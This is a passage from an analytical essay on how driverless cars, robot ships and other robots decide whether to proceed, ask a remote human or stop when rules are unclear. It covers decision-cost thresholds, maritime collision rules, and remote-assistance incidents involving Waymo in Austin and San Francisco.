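Panels of interpreters have a similar weakness when their members learned from similar material. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) reports an example from answers to mock Thai bar examination questions. The official grading rules do not specify how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and a third gave 1 or 2. Of 26 language models, 22 marked in or near the higher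 range. None marked as strictly as the third examiner, and more capable models came no closer to doing so. A detector that relied on disagreement among those 22 would have classified the grading rule as clear.

The dispute concerned only three answers to one question, so it shows that models can converge in this way but not how often they do. This is compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models disagree more where people do. Their average of 0.250 on divided texts is about what an 11–2 split among 13 models would give, so most of the models often agreed even when people were divided.

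The usual way of choosing models makes this worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers tend to select a model judge for its agreement with a panel of people. A model that shared the minority's reading would score badly on that test, and the developers would discard it. A designer who wants to detect disagreement should use varied interpreters, for example by telling some to read narrowly and others broadly, and should keep people who have held minority readings on the panel.

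### Counting missed cases and needless questions

The paired tasks in *AmbiK* suggest a simple way to measure any of these detectors. An evaluator can count how often the robot fails to ask about the ambiguous version of a preference task, and how often it asks needlessly about the clear version. The two versions are otherwise almost identical, so a detector cannot do well by responding to long sentences or crowded kitchens. A robot that always asks would miss no ambiguous cases, but it would ask 1,000 needless questions, one for each clear version.

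Designers need to report the two error rates separately, because the share of useful questions in a balanced test is a poor guide to the share on the street, where settled cases are far more common. If a detector asks about 90 per cent of unsettled cases and 10 per cent of settled ones, 90 per cent of its questions are useful in a test with equal numbers of each. If only 20 in 1,000 encounters are unsettled, 16 per cent of its questions are useful.

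Once the robot is at work, needless questions are fairly easy to count because every question leaves a record of the scene, the robot's preferred action and the answer. A reviewer can use this record to check whether the rules settled the case and whether the robot's preference was right. A missed case leaves no such record, because the robot treated it as settled and logged it like any ordinary encounter. Usually nothing bad happens. Crashes and complaints reveal some missed cases, but only those that ended badly.

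The remedy is to review a random sample of the encounters in which the robot did not ask. The earlier robot with the high threshold missed 6 unsettled cases and sent 63 questions in every 1,000 encounters. Over 100,000 encounters, it would send 6,300 questions and leave 93,700 encounters unflagged, about 600 of them missed cases. If reviewers examine one unflagged encounter in 100, they look at 937 and can expect to find about 6 missed cases. Multiplying 6 by 100 gives the right estimate of 600, but a count of 6 is also compatible with a true total anywhere from about 220 to 1,300. Examining one in 10 would narrow the range to about 460 to 770, but would require reviewing 9,370 encounters.

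Nakamura and colleagues propose a related correction for text analysis. They use disagreement among models to flag texts that are probably ambiguous, have people check a random subset, and extrapolate the errors found there to the full set. They note that marking a clear text as ambiguous makes the final estimate less precise, while missing an ambiguous one makes it look more certain than it should.

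Reviewers can also overlook an unsettled case, especially if they see only the robot's summary. "Slow vehicle ahead, left lane clear" accurately describes the traffic break on Interstate 280 but gives no reason to stop. More than one reviewer should watch the original video, since a case on which careful reviewers disagree is probably one the rules did not settle. Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting a text as ambiguous whenever a reviewer cannot rule out a defensible alternative reading. Applied to robots, that standard will raise the count of missed cases, including some that a court would have found easy.

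## Choosing to act, ask or stop

Once a robot has flagged a case as possibly unsettled, it can go ahead, ask a person, or stop. All three can cause problems. A taxi that wrongly passes the parcel van may meet an oncoming car, while one that asks or waits holds up traffic.

### The reject option

Engineers designing machines to read printed characters faced a similar choice in the 1950s. A machine could guess at a smudged character or reject it and leave it for a person. Chow (1957) treated this as a problem in decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Engineers now call the result Chow's rule, usually citing a paper he published in 1970.

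*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and *c*, between 0 and 0.5, to declining to answer. The machine should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is right is no more than 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, an answer that is 85 per cent likely to be right has an expected penalty of 0.15, so the machine should decline and take the lower penalty of 0.1.

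*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a *c* that can vary from case to case. Mobile robots need this flexibility because declining to act is much riskier for a driverless taxi on a level crossing than beside an empty lay-by.

### A threshold for asking

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost. A robot that declines by asking a person runs a further risk, because the person may approve the wrong action. Let *p* be the probability that proceeding is wrong, *W* the cost of that error, *A* the cost of asking, and *e* the chance that the person approves when proceeding is wrong. Then the expected costs are:

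Proceeding: pW

Asking: A + peW

Asking is cheaper when A + peW is less than pW, which rearranges to

p > A / ((1 − e)W)

If the person never wrongly approves, *e* is zero and this is Chow's rule with *c* equal to A/W.

Suppose a robot loses 1,000 points for an error and 2 for asking a question, and the person it asks approves 5 per cent of wrong actions. The robot should ask when the chance of error is above 2/950, or about 0.2 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance of error, it would lose 10 points on average by proceeding and 2.5 by asking, so it should ask. If delay raises the penalty for a question to 60 points, the threshold rises to about 6.3 per cent, and the robot should proceed at the same 1 per cent chance of error.

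The adviser's quality affects the threshold much less. If the person wrongly approved half the time and the penalty for asking were still 2 points, the threshold would rise only to 0.4 per cent. When the penalty is small, even a poor adviser is worth asking, although many of the errors would get through. The penalty depends largely on where the robot waits and how many other robots are waiting for the same staff.

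A third option is to stop. Suppose pulling over and giving up the trip carries a penalty of 30 points and prevents the error entirely. The choice with the lowest penalty is then as follows.

| Choice | If asking costs 2 points | If asking costs 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | *p* is below 0.2% | *p* is below 3% |
| Ask | *p* is between 0.2% and 56% | Never |
| Stop | *p* is above 56% | *p* is above 3% |

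When asking causes little disruption, the robot should stop without asking only if it is probably wrong, because the risk that someone mistakenly approves its plan is then worse than giving up the trip. If the robot would have to block a lane for a minute to ask, pulling over is always better.

### What the formula leaves out

People also refuse actions that would have been fine. If *r* is the chance of a wrongful refusal and *R* its cost, asking costs a further (1 − p)rR, and the threshold becomes

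p > (A + rR) / ((1 − e)W + rR)

If asking carries only a small penalty, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal, penalised at 30 points, the threshold for asking rises from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. An operator that counts only wrongful approvals will therefore have its robots ask too often.

A more serious difficulty is that the robot can only estimate *p*, using detectors like those already described. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates. A threshold of 0.2 per cent requires the robot to distinguish a 1-in-100 chance of error from a 1-in-1,000 chance, and few detectors are that accurate on rare cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. A taxi company could likewise set a lower threshold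 for emergency scenes than for parked vans if its software tended to be overconfident about emergencies.

The formula also needs a penalty for breaking the law. Suppose crossing a solid line would harm nobody and the operator sets the penalty at 20 points, roughly equivalent to the expected fine. If asking a question loses few points, the robot proceeds whenever the chance that crossing is illegal is below 10.5 per cent. A fleet that met 1,000 such cases a day, each with a 10 per cent chance of being illegal, would proceed in all of them and commit about 100 offences a day, as if the law allowed crossing for a fee.

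Raising the penalty until the fleet always asks would prevent this, but the number would then reflect a policy about obeying the law instead of an estimate of harm. It is more honest to remove every action that the rules clearly forbid and use the formula only where it is unclear how they apply. German law goes further, requiring an automated vehicle to stop if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. If Hart was right that some cases have no legal answer, the robot cannot estimate the probability of being legally wrong in those cases, because there isn't one. The operator then has to decide how much risk of later blame it will accept.

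### Doubt at sea

Lawmakers can avoid some of these calculations by deciding in advance what someone in doubt must assume. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea do this in several rules. The official British text is in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*. Rule 7 requires every vessel to use all available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision, and "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." Under Rule 13, a vessel in any doubt about whether she is overtaking another must assume that she is and keep clear. Under Rule 14, a power-driven vessel in any doubt about whether she is meeting another head-on must assume that she is and turn to starboard (right). The U.S. Coast Guard's handbook (2013) words Rule 7 the same way for both international and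 inland waters.

Rule 7 requires a vessel in doubt to assume the more dangerous situation, while Rules 13 and 14 require her to assume the one in which she herself has to act. A crossing encounter can be as dangerous as a head-on one, but the rules may let her hold her course and leave the manoeuvre to the other ship.

Suppose two motor ships, the *Alder* and the *Birch*, are on nearly opposite courses and will collide if neither turns. The *Alder* has the *Birch* slightly to the right of dead ahead, and the *Birch* has the *Alder* slightly to the left. Rule 14 applies to a vessel "ahead or nearly ahead", but doesn't define "nearly ahead" in degrees. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) notes that programs can therefore classify such encounters differently, depending on how their designers interpret the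 rules.

| Type of encounter | What the *Alder* must do | What the *Birch* must do |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Turn right | Turn right |
| Crossing | Keep out of the way, normally by turning right to pass behind the *Birch* | Keep her course and speed |

The *Alder* turns right whether the encounter is head-on or crossing, so only the *Birch*'s duty is in doubt. Rule 14 resolves that doubt by requiring the *Birch* to treat the encounter as head-on and turn right too, so the ships pass left side to left side. If the *Birch*'s software instead classifies the encounter as a crossing with certainty, the *Birch* holds its course and the *Alder* still turns away. The ships can therefore classify the encounter differently and still avoid each other.

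Turning right by default can create a risk of collision if the ships would otherwise have passed safely, each on the other's right. A ship that turns right out of caution cuts across the path of the other, which may be holding its course because its crew expects to pass clear.

Rule 14's doubt clause covers both doubt about the other ship's heading and borderline cases of "nearly". A robot ship can apply the clause without asking anyone. But the ship's designers still have to decide what counts as "any doubt", since software that works with probabilities rarely puts one at exactly 0 or 100%.

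### Ships that act on a possibility

In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) used model vessels to test an approach in which a ship takes evasive action as soon as it cannot rule out an encounter. This follows the same logic as the doubt clauses, though the researchers do not invoke them.

Before the tests, the researchers measured how the water disturbed a vessel in about 100 runs across a laboratory pool. They simulated those disturbances to calculate the range of positions, headings and speeds a vessel might have over the next 2.5 seconds. During a test, the ship's software scores how well each of these possible movements fits the definition of a head-on or crossing encounter. A positive score means the movement counts as an encounter, and a negative score means it does not. The ship turns right once the highest score becomes positive, even if other possible movements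 still score negative.

The calculated range contains at least 95 per cent of the other vessel's possible tracks, so the software can still ignore some unlikely ones. In effect, the researchers had to replace "any doubt" with a number. They also had to choose a boundary for "nearly ahead" and set it at 10 degrees on either side.

A one-metre model tugboat then met a 2.6-metre model drillship in still water and in waves about 3 centimetres high. The researchers compared their method with two others, running 40 trials of each. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

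| Method | What triggers the turn | Missed encounters | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approach | The ships' current movements will soon bring them close together | 1 | 1 |
| Single prediction | One predicted track for the other ship leads to an encounter | 5 | 5 |
| Range of predictions | Any track in the range leads to an encounter | 0 | 0 |

In three of the four combinations of water conditions and encounter type, the ship using a range of predictions turned two to three seconds earlier than the ship using a single prediction. For crossings in waves, there was almost no difference. The trials show the benefit of acting on a possibility, but every trial included an encounter, so they don't show how often the cautious ship would turn unnecessarily. The vessels also had only about 4 by 7 metres to manoeuvre in.

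*pacSTL* (2025), an earlier simulation study by the same group, compared turning when an encounter was possible with waiting until it was certain. The runs with the early turn lasted 142 time steps and those with the late turn 147, so turning early did not take longer. The comparison covers only four runs of one head-on encounter.

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) uses the opposite design. Its ship starts to give way only after the conditions for an encounter have lasted for a set reaction time. This keeps the ship from swerving in response to a momentary error, but it delays the response to a real encounter.

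Other researchers replace the ambiguous words with graded scales. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a program that combines distance, speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". Advice to "slightly adjust" fits poorly with Rule 8, which calls for alterations large enough for the other ship to notice and warns against a succession of small ones. Formalising the regulations remains difficult, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026).

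Operators on land can write similar defaults. Waymo did so when it updated its software to slow down for possible construction zones. A company could also instruct its cars to assume that patrol cars weaving across a freeway are holding traffic back. If the assumption is wrong, the car loses a minute behind a slow vehicle. Such a default is useful only if it leads to an action that other road users can anticipate and that has only minor consequences if the assumption is wrong.

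### What a robot does while it waits

Rule 8 also requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. A road vehicle can do the same in steps, which differ in how much time they gain and who bears the consequences.

| Step | What it gains | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Time to observe and to receive an answer, with every route still open | A few seconds, or a crash from behind on a fast road |
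| Hold in the lane | A longer wait, from a position where the car can still see the problem | A blocked lane |
| Pull over | A longer wait with the lane clear | A search for space, a worse view and perhaps a blocked cycle lane |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | A stable stop that needs no answer soon | The end of the trip, and a vehicle that someone may have to collect |

Slowing down is often enough. A taxi 100 metres from a row of cones whose meaning is unclear reaches them in about 7 seconds at 30 miles an hour, but in 22 seconds at 10 miles an hour. The extra time may be enough for a remote assistant to look at the cones. Pulling over may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but a vehicle with a serious fault may have to stop in its lane. A delivery robot moves slowly enough to stop almost anywhere, although it may block a wheelchair user if it stops on a dropped kerb.

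A robot that holds in its lane while it waits for an answer needs a deadline, since it doesn't know when the answer will come. Suppose it loses half a point for each second it holds and 30 points if it pulls over, however long the wait. If the answer will arrive within 60 seconds, the robot loses less by holding, and otherwise it should pull over at once. Since it doesn't know which is true, it can hold for 60 seconds and then pull over if no answer has come. At worst it loses 60 points when it could have lost only 30, which is twice the smallest possible loss, and no other fixed deadline guarantees a lower ratio.

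While it waits, the robot also has to update the penalty for holding. If an ambulance arrives behind it and the penalty becomes 50 points a second, another 30 points accumulate in 0.6 seconds. The robot should then move immediately if it has somewhere to go, even if nobody has answered its question.

### The ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. A bystander filmed a Waymo self-driving car blocking the street as an ambulance approached with its lights flashing. Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting* describes the car stopping sideways, then starting and stopping while witnesses shouted at it. The ambulance driver had to look for another route, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). In CBS News'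 *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, a police officer appears to talk to the company through the car's external speaker before getting in and driving it away.

Waymo told Fox News that the car was on its way to a passenger when it identified a "road blockage" and began a U-turn. When the ambulance appeared mid-turn, the car "briefly yielded" and a nearby officer helped it. Waymo later gave city and state officials a fuller account in confidence, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

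The stationary car was in the way, but none of this shows that uncertainty caused the stop. The software's confidence may have been high throughout, and it may have applied a rule to stop for ambulances, which works at the kerb but not halfway through a U-turn.

KSAT reported that the video shows the officer moving the car within two minutes of arriving, while police later told a city council committee that it took a few minutes. Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. But more than 20 units responded, so one blocked ambulance mattered less than it might have on an ordinary call.

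A similar problem arose in Dallas after a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews. After such incidents, Texas moved to require driverless fleets to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

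### Caution and decisiveness

The main argument for caution is that people can usually undo a stop but not a collision. A stopped robot can also keep observing, and it may receive an answer to its question. Errors in *p* strengthen the argument, because a robot that goes ahead after mistaking a 5 per cent chance of a serious crash for a 0.1 per cent chance risks a far greater loss than one that makes the opposite mistake and asks a needless question.

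Those who favor acting over stopping can reply that the company decides when its cars stop, but much of the harm falls on other people. An operator that counts only its own lost fares will overlook the patient in an ambulance blocked by a stopped car. Cars that run the same software may also all stop at once, as happened when Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco.

Stopping can also confuse others who expect the robot to keep moving. For this reason, Rule 17 of the collision regulations requires a vessel with priority to keep its course and speed, so that the other vessel can plan around it. The vessel with priority may act once it becomes apparent that the other is failing to give way, and must act when the other can no longer avoid a collision alone. A robot ship that slowed down at the first doubt about what the other vessel would do could disrupt that vessel's manoeuvre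 to avoid it.

The collision regulations require vessels to be cautious in judging a situation and decisive in responding to it. A vessel in doubt must assume that it has to act, then do so early and clearly enough for others to see. A car that repeatedly creeps forward and stops is neither cautious nor decisive, because it stays in the way and nobody can tell what it will do next.

A robot should be cautious when it can wait somewhere harmless and either the possible error is grave or the wait is likely to bring useful information. The taxi behind the parcel van should wait, since the van's driver will probably be back within a minute. At the police traffic break, a car should stay behind the patrol cars even if it is fairly sure they are not giving an order. A robot should act decisively when it is already in somebody's way and has a safe path out, when others are relying on it to continue,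 or when the doubt is over something trivial, such as which of two equally good entrances to use.

Sometimes both moving and stopping are dangerous, as when a car is on a level crossing and a lorry blocks the road ahead. No threshold gives a good answer there, so the robot has to be cautious before it drives onto the tracks. The same is true of a U-turn in a narrow street near an emergency. A taxi should wait at the kerb if it is unsure it can complete the turn, but once it is halfway round it should clear the street as soon as it has a safe path.

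## Asking a person, and what can go wrong with the answer

A driverless taxi that stops at the kerb to get advice depends on a distant person to read the scene correctly and reply in time. The public knew little about how companies organise this remote assistance until February 2026, when Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about it to seven of them. One of the seven, Aurora, runs driverless lorries. The others, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, run driverless passenger vehicles or develop the technology for them.

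All seven replied. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the job to the help a dispatcher gives a lorry driver. Waymo, in its letter, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its remote assistants, whom it calls agents, wait for a question, answer it and return to a common pool, rather than watching a particular car.

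### One request from start to finish

The car's software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a van that leaves the car little room to pass. Waymo's cars also send requests in some situations where the software "can confidently proceed", as an extra precaution. While the request is open, the car may slow down, stop or carry on.

Waymo's system then looks for an available agent certified to handle that type of request. The simplest requests involve checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean, and harder ones involve finding a path around an obstacle. A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

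Next, the agent examines the scene. Zoox says in its letter that its agents can see and hear what the software does, and can also see what it plans to do. Motional's cars send a proposed plan along with the outside camera images. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.

The person's reply may be a fact, an approval or a path, and the car checks it against current conditions before acting. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the human agent proposed a path back into the lane, and the car followed it.

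Waymo says its agents reply within "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. In some of these cases the software could presumably have managed without asking, and in others the obstruction, such as a stopped van, probably moved.

Sometimes the robot gets no answer. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe without one, for example by pulling off the freeway. If nobody can help a Motional car remotely, it stays where it has stopped, and the company may send someone to it.

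Agents also do things a car cannot. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

### Advice and remote driving

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their agents cannot drive the vehicles. The exception is Tesla, whose agents may, as a last resort, take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, which saves waiting for someone to collect it. Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool that lets an agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

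The distinction matters most for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where its agents work | One-way latency, in milliseconds | Can an agent drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
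| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

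At 30 miles an hour, a car travels more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. With that delay each way, a remote driver would see the view from more than 3 metres back, and the car would travel as far again before a braking command reached it. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for advice.

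A quarter-second delay makes little difference to a stationary car. The agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply, and in five seconds a pedestrian can step off the kerb and walk across a lane. The software therefore has to check the advice when it arrives, however fast the connection is. The extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines, which Markey's office treats as a safety risk, is a small part of the total delay.

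Its concern about driving licences is stronger. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine licence. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive, but they have not had to pass a US driving test.

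None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the raw number immaterial to its software's performance and also a trade secret. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. These shares show how the mix of interactions changed, but not whether the total fell.

Markey's office wants the figure because it suspects that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. A low rate would not prove the companies right, because the cars could also be failing to recognize when they need help. The figure is more useful for calculating what share of agents' answers are wrong or late, which outsiders cannot do without knowing how many requests agents handle. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing legislation, according to Axios'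 *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles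 passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

Texas law clearly requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its signals and to remain stopped, so the doubt was about the facts. It was daylight and the weather was clear, so the signals should have been easy to see. The car had correctly stopped when it asked, but the answer led it to drive on when it should have stayed where it was.

The board gives only the order of events. It does not explain why the software was uncertain or why the agent said "No". The passing cars may have made the software less certain of its reading of the bus, but that is a guess. The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the board, whose account is preliminary and which had yet to determine the probable cause.

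Markey's office asks about two possible explanations, and neither fits well. One is that the agent lacked a US driving licence, but the agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo agents without US licences work overseas. The other is that the agent received outdated images over a slow connection, but the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so images a fraction of a second old would probably have shown them too.

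The office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says in its letter that its software refuses unsafe paths. In Austin the agent gave information instead of a path, and the lane past the bus was presumably empty, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. The software could have rejected the answer only by continuing to rely on its own evidence that the bus was loading.

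### The earlier school bus recall

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, apparently for a different reason. The Austin school district had documented 19 cases by late November 2025, according to an email from NHTSA's investigator to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

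Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had updated the affected cars by 17 November and recalled 3,067 of them in December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The district told NHTSA of five more cases in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district also lent the company seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

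In footage from a bus's side camera, the software fault and the wrong answer of 12 January would both appear as a car that stops and then goes. The district's count therefore cannot show how many of the later cases involved an agent. The two problems also need different remedies, since an update that helps the software stay stopped may not help if the software accepts a person's wrong answer that the signals are off.

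On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and that the agency intends to determine their causes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

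### What is known about agents' mistakes

Markey also asked the companies about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question in its letter. The Austin case is public because the bus had cameras and the safety board investigated.

The companies monitor their agents. Waymo scores them on correctness and handling time, and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. May Mobility looks for past sessions that an agent could have handled better and turns them into training simulations. Tesla audits a random sample of requests. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. An audit of procedures does not measure how often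 agents make mistakes, and no company published an error rate in its letter.

Some of these controls could work against each other. Looking at a bus twice takes longer, so a target for handling time discourages a second look. Instant decertification may discourage agents from reporting a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns, which should make such reports more likely. Its agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. The letters contain no evidence on which schedule leads to fewer errors.

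The mix of questions may also affect accuracy. In visual search experiments, people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Suppose cars recognise most loading buses without help, so they usually send the school bus prompt when they see a parked bus or a yellow lorry. The correct answer is then nearly always "no", and an agent who has given it 50 times in a row may only glance at the next image and miss a loading bus. A company could test for this by mixing recorded images of loading buses into the agents' ordinary work and counting the wrong answers.

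### A late answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

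But sometimes a car asked an agent to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests came at once that they formed a backlog. At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said the slow replies left some cars stopped at junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

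The law and the facts were fairly clear at most of these junctions, so many of the requests were probably needless. Some may have been useful, because police officers were directing traffic by hand at certain junctions and the four-way stop rule did not apply there.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes figures that Waymo gave state regulators, alongside the city's own records. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually moved off without anyone having to collect it. The remaining stops, about 64, are consistent with the 63 or more manual retrievals mentioned at the hearing, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

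The 96 per cent figure does not show how long the cars stood still. Waymo claimed confidentiality for the detailed records, so the city could not see whether a typical stop lasted 3 minutes or 30. The figures also do not separate cars waiting for an agent from cars stuck in ordinary gridlock.

Some of the delays were serious. A stationary Waymo stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later. Immobilised Waymos also blocked city transit vehicles in seven recorded incidents, holding up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

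The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline should have bypassed the backlog, but the power cut increased calls to it too. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., which stopped new trips but did not remove the cars already standing in the street. The largest number of incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m.

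The city received 42 reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its staff were too busy to record every incident, and that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

### Seventy agents and a power cut

Even a well-staffed service can fall behind if requests arrive faster than its agents can clear them. For example, if 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, together they can clear 140 requests a minute.

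On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars might each ask a question once every 30 minutes, for an average of 100 questions a minute. If the cars ask for unrelated reasons, such as a parked van in one city and a forgotten bag in another, the total varies little. Its standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10, so a minute with as many as 140 questions would be four standard deviations above the average and would occur less than once in 10,000 minutes. A manager with these figures could reasonably conclude that the service had more agents than it needed.

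Now suppose the power fails in one city and 750 of the cars start asking every 10 minutes instead of every 30. They send 75 requests a minute, and the other 2,250 cars send another 75. The agents still clear only 140 of these 150 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 requests are waiting. The next car to ask waits just over two minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

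Seven more agents would have been enough to keep up in this example, since 77 agents clear 154 requests a minute. But agents may also take longer to read each scene when the lights are out. At 45 seconds a request, 70 agents clear only 93 a minute, and the backlog at first grows by nearly 60 a minute. Stationary cars then block the traffic around them, including other driverless cars, which may send more requests. The backlog's growth slows only because a waiting car does not send a second request.

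The averages are misleading because they assume that requests are unrelated. In the power cut, every car in the area meets the same problem within a few minutes, which can't be predicted from the ordinary variation in demand. A city-wide flood or earthquake would have the same effect.

These figures are illustrative, because Waymo has not published its real request rate. Even if the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals between the first fire call at 2:18 p.m. and the suspension at 5:55 p.m., and had asked about every one, they would have averaged only 32 requests a minute. Seventy agents working at 30 seconds a request could have handled this easily. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer to answer, or competed with other work. Fewer agents may also have been on duty that day than the 70 Waymo reported in February, and perhaps only some of them were certified for this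 type of request.

Better software can make the problem worse. Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile and says staffing will change accordingly. If the cars no longer need help with vans and forgotten bags, the company will need fewer agents per car on an average day. But if they still need help with dark traffic signals, the next power cut will produce as many requests as before, with fewer people to answer them. Staffing should therefore depend on the largest event the company is prepared to handle, as well as on the average day.

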